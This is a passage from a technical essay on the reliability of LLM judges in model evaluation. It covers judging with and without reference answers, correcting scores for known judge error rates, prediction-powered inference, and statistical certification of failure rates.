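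The LLM judges did much better, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.97 on three of the four question sets. On the fourth they ranged from 0.30 to 0.76, partly because the models got most of those questions right, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Badshah and Sajjad also tried using two judges, with a third to settle disagreements. This method agreed with people better than any single judge did in all 16 combinations of model and question set, but it can't correct a mistake that the first two judges share.

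When exact matching or a well-built test grades an answer wrongly, it does so every time, so correcting the answer key or the test once fixes the error for every model. An LLM judge can pass an answer on one run and fail the same answer on the next.

### Judging with and without the answer

Judges are least reliable when they have no reference. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judge models rate responses to 5,000 prompts ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most consistent judges gave their own most common rating only 70–80% of the time.

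The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Each prompt had two responses, one of which GPT-4 preferred. On a five-point scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge rated the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs, tied the two in 42.5% and got the order wrong in 7.4%. A ten-point scale reduced the ties to 27.1% but raised the wrong orderings to 11.7%. Evaluators with access to the judge's token probabilities can average the possible ratings, weighted by probability, instead of taking a single one. If the judge gives a 60% probability to a rating of 4 and 40% to a rating of 5, the score is 4.4. This breaks most ties, and it improved average accuracy by up to 5 points.

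Girrbach and colleagues never gave their judges a reference. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, compared both conditions. Four small open-weight judges rated answers already known to be right or wrong on a five-point scale, for 500 questions from each of three benchmarks:

| | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating of right answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
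| Mean rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |
| Difference | 1.59 | 3.30 |
| Right answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |

The second column is probably too optimistic. The right answers were the benchmark's own, so a judge given the reference only had to match the two texts, whereas a real model would word its answer differently. The first column may be too pessimistic for current judges, since the four models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and a larger one would answer more of the questions correctly on its own.

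Studies of real outputs suggest that LLM judges given a reference answer are very good at grading short factual answers. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on 98.0% to 100% of answers, depending on the type of question. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), the researchers checked 30 verdicts and found one error, though a sample that small is compatible with an error rate as high as 17%. The judge had ignored the reference and accepted an answer to a different reading of an ambiguous question.

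If no reference exists, evaluators can have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this improves grading when the judge's answer is right but worsens it when the answer is wrong, because the judge then marks down correct answers. This is a serious drawback for testing frontier models, which may be able to answer questions that the judge can't.

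Other material in the judge's prompt also affects the ratings. Guerra and colleagues had judges rate the same answer with and without comments from other agents. When all the comments supported the correct answer, Mistral-7B tended to rate answers higher than it did without comments, while GPT-4o and three other judges tended to rate them lower. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if the judge received the same kind of material for both.

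### When the reference is wrong

An LLM judge with a wrong reference can either follow it or fall back on its own knowledge. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct references with wrong ones. For each question, the judge graded one answer that matched the wrong reference and one that matched the original. They counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the reference supplied. These are results for a set of science questions, where the replacement was a random answer of the same general type:

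| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with the wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

A judge that rejected every answer would score 50% here, and one that relied entirely on its own correct knowledge would score close to zero. Most errors came from rejecting answers that matched the wrong reference. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers chose wrong references that matched what the judge had learned, so the larger loss came from the conflict with the judge's knowledge and not from the replacement itself.

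Lee, Hwang and colleagues conclude that all the judges lose substantial accuracy, but GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Reasoning also greatly reduced the loss for Qwen-3-30B. The random replacements were often absurd, whereas errors in real answer keys tend to be plausible. With plausible wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions fell only to 77.1%.

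A judge that follows a wrong answer key penalises correct answers. But if it follows the key on some items and its own knowledge on others, nobody can tell what standard the score is based on. It is better to instruct the judge to follow the key and separately flag any entries that seem wrong, so that experts can review them.

### Correcting for known error rates

If evaluators know how often a judge errs, they can correct its average score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 for imperfect screening tests. It needs two figures:

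- *sensitivity*: the share of right answers that the judge passes;
- *specificity*: the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

If the model's true accuracy is *a*, the judge passes a share *a* × sensitivity because it recognises right answers, and a share (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity) because it misses wrong ones. The observed score is the sum:

observed = *a* × sensitivity + (1 − *a*) × (1 − specificity)

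Collecting the terms with *a* gives

observed = *a* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for *a* gives the correction:

*a* = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes right and wrong answers equally often. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, it multiplies the gap between their scores by *J*, which shrinks the gap but keeps the models in the same order. For example, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has a *J* of 0.6, so it turns a 5-point gap into a 3-point one.

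The ranking is no longer reliable if the judge is more lenient toward one model. Suppose models A and B both score 70%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.8 for A's answers but only 0.7 for B's, perhaps because B's wrong answers sound more convincing. A's true accuracy is then 0.5/0.7, or 71.4%, and B's is 0.4/0.6, or 66.7%, so the models appear tied when they are almost 5 points apart.

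*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that real judges can do worse than this. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but grades from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Correcting both models' scores with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. With separate error rates for each model, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

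The interval is so wide because the formula divides by *J*, which also magnifies the chance error. If people have marked *m*₁ right answers and *m*₀ wrong ones to measure the judge's error rates, and the judge has graded *n* other answers with an observed score of *p*, then

variance of *a* = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *a*² × sens(1 − sens)/*m*₁ + (1 − *a*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*m*₀] / *J*²

Having the judge grade more answers reduces only the first term. The other two depend on the human marking, so evaluators may do better using the human marks alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it can grade unlimited answers, Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula implies that both rates must be above 85% for the judge to improve on the human marks when the model's accuracy is 50%, and above about 93% when its accuracy is 90%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate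 enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

A different method, prediction-powered inference, gets more out of the same human marks. People grade a random sample of the answers that the judge has graded, and the evaluator adds the average human-minus-judge gap on that sample to the judge's average on all the answers:

estimate = judge's mean on all items + mean of (human − judge) on the sample

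Suppose the judge passes 70% of 5,000 answers. People also grade 300 of them and disagree with the judge on 36 (12%), failing 24 that it passed and passing 12 that it failed. Their pass rate on those 300 is therefore 12/300, or 4 points, lower than the judge's, so the estimated pass rate for all 5,000 is 66%.

The judge's mean has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3/5,000, or 0.000042. The human-minus-judge difference is −1 or +1 on 12% of the sample and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.04² = 0.1184. Dividing by 300 gives 0.000395 for the variance of the mean difference. The standard error of the combined estimate is the square root of the sum of the two variances, or 2.1 points. The human grades alone would give a standard error of √(0.66 × 0.34/300), or 2.7 points. Combining the 300 human grades with the judge's grades is therefore about as informative as using 510 human grades alone.

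The error-rate correction also gives 66% for these data, but its standard error is 2.7 points, no smaller than with the human grades alone. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that a refined form of prediction-powered inference was more precise than the correction.

The basic method can still do harm if the judge is bad enough. With disagreement on 30% of the sample, the standard error in the example would be 3.2 points. The refined form, PPI++, prevents this by giving the judge a weight *λ*:

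estimate = human mean on the sample + *λ* × (judge's mean on all items − judge's mean on the sample)

Setting *λ* = 1 gives the basic method, and setting *λ* = 0 uses only the human grades. The evaluator chooses the *λ* that minimises the variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 still missed the true gap of 4.8.

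Prediction-powered inference needs a human-graded sample that resembles the answers being evaluated. Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and people grade a sample of answers from a model with 50% accuracy. The judge passes 60% of them, so the gap between the model's accuracy and the judge's pass rate is −10 points. A later model has 90% accuracy, and the judge passes 84% of its answers. Prediction-powered inference with the old gap gives 84 − 10, or 74%, while the error-rate correction gives the correct 90%, from (0.84 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1). Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the correction for this reason. But it assumes that the judge has the same error rates for both models, which was badly wrong in Fiedler's biology test. Evaluators who can have people grade a fresh sample from each model should use prediction-powered inference.

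### Certifying that failures are rare enough

Before a release, the developer may only need to know whether a model's failure rate is below some tolerance. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The evaluator assumes that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance and certifies the model only if the judge's results make that assumption implausible.

Suppose the tolerance is 25% bad responses, and the judge flags 90% of bad responses and 10% of good ones. For a model exactly at the tolerance, the judge would flag 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75, or 30% of responses. To keep the risk of certifying such a model to about 5%, the flagged share has to be at least 1.645 standard errors below 30%, where the standard error includes the uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

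With 10,000 judged responses and 100 that people have also labelled, 20 of them as bad, the margin is 5 points, so the model qualifies only if the judge flags fewer than 25% of responses. If the model's true failure rate is 20%, the judge will flag about 26%, and the model will not qualify even though it is well within the tolerance. If the evaluator knew the judge's error rates exactly, the limit would be 29.2% and the model would pass. Feng and colleagues call the loss from not knowing these rates exactly the oracle gap. Certifying this model would take about 200 human labels without the judge and about 160 with it, so the 10,000 judged responses save only about 40 labels.

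Experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies gave similar results. The test kept false certifications near 5%, and when the judge was reliable, it certified acceptable models more often than a test using only human labels. Prediction-powered methods usually did even better. Feng and colleagues accept this because their method shows how the judge errs, which helps evaluators choose a better one. Evaluators should make that choice on separate data, because picking the judge that looks best on the calibration sample raises the risk of false certification.

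Feng and colleagues claim guaranteed control of false certifications even with small samples, but their proof relies on a normal approximation, which they concede may be poor for very small calibration sets or rare failures. This is a serious limitation for safety tests. With a tolerated failure rate of 1%, a random sample of 100 responses from a borderline model would contain about one failure, which is too few to estimate how many failures the judge misses. Measuring a 90% detection rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 failures, or 3,500 random responses.

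### Human labels that are themselves wrong or disputed

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a perfect judge gives it a score of 90%. If the human graders mislabel 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, they will pass 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the answers. Both the error-rate correction and prediction-powered inference will then change the accurate score of 90% to 82%.

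Lee, Zeng and colleagues assume that evaluators have already settled any disagreement between human graders. But qualified people may still disagree after review, and Feng and colleagues leave that case to future work.

Prediction-powered inference can handle disagreement among human graders with a small change, because the human score doesn't have to be 0 or 1. If three of five physicians pass a reply, its human score can be 0.6. The method then estimates the average share of physicians who would pass a reply, rather than the share of replies that are correct. The error-rate correction can't do this, because it requires every answer to be either right or wrong.

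Evaluators can also repeat the calculation for each group of experts. Suppose the judge passes 70% of all replies, and on the sample the strict physicians pass 8 points fewer than the judge and the lenient ones 1 point fewer. The estimates are then 62% and 69%, so with a release threshold of 65%, the decision depends on which physicians the developer trusts. These calculations require several grades for each reply. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025), which trains judges to predict the spread of human ratings, notes that most existing datasets have only one annotation per item. A form that makes raters choose one answer when they would accept more than one will also distort the correction.

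### Using the judge on the next model

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel out when it compares a model before and after a change, as long as the biases stay the same and the judge can detect at least part of the change. This is plausible for a small update, but less so for a new model that makes subtler mistakes or writes in a different style. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows a judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output, but evaluators still need information about how the judge treats the new model's outputs.

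Fiedler recommends measuring *J* separately for each model and not sharing error rates between models if the values differ. Finding no significant difference is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, Mistral Large's *J* did not differ significantly between Gemma and Qwen, but correcting with shared error rates put Gemma 8.9 points behind Qwen, with an interval that excluded zero, when Gemma was actually 0.3 points ahead.

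The check also requires a lot of human grading. In the false-tie example, the judge's specificity was 0.8 for one model and 0.7 for the other. If people identify 100 wrong answers from each model, the standard error of the difference in specificity is 6.1 points, so the check will miss the 10-point difference more often than not. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 290 wrong answers from each model. To find that many, people would have to grade some 900 to 1,000 answers from each.

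A cheaper option is to have people grade 300 fresh answers from each model and apply prediction-powered inference to each sample. If the judge and the human graders disagreed about as often as in the earlier example, the estimated gap between the models would have a standard error of about 3 points. That is too large to establish a 4.8-point lead, but the evaluator would at least report an uncertain gap, whereas the judge's raw scores on 5,000 answers from each model would show a tie with a standard error of only 0.9 points.
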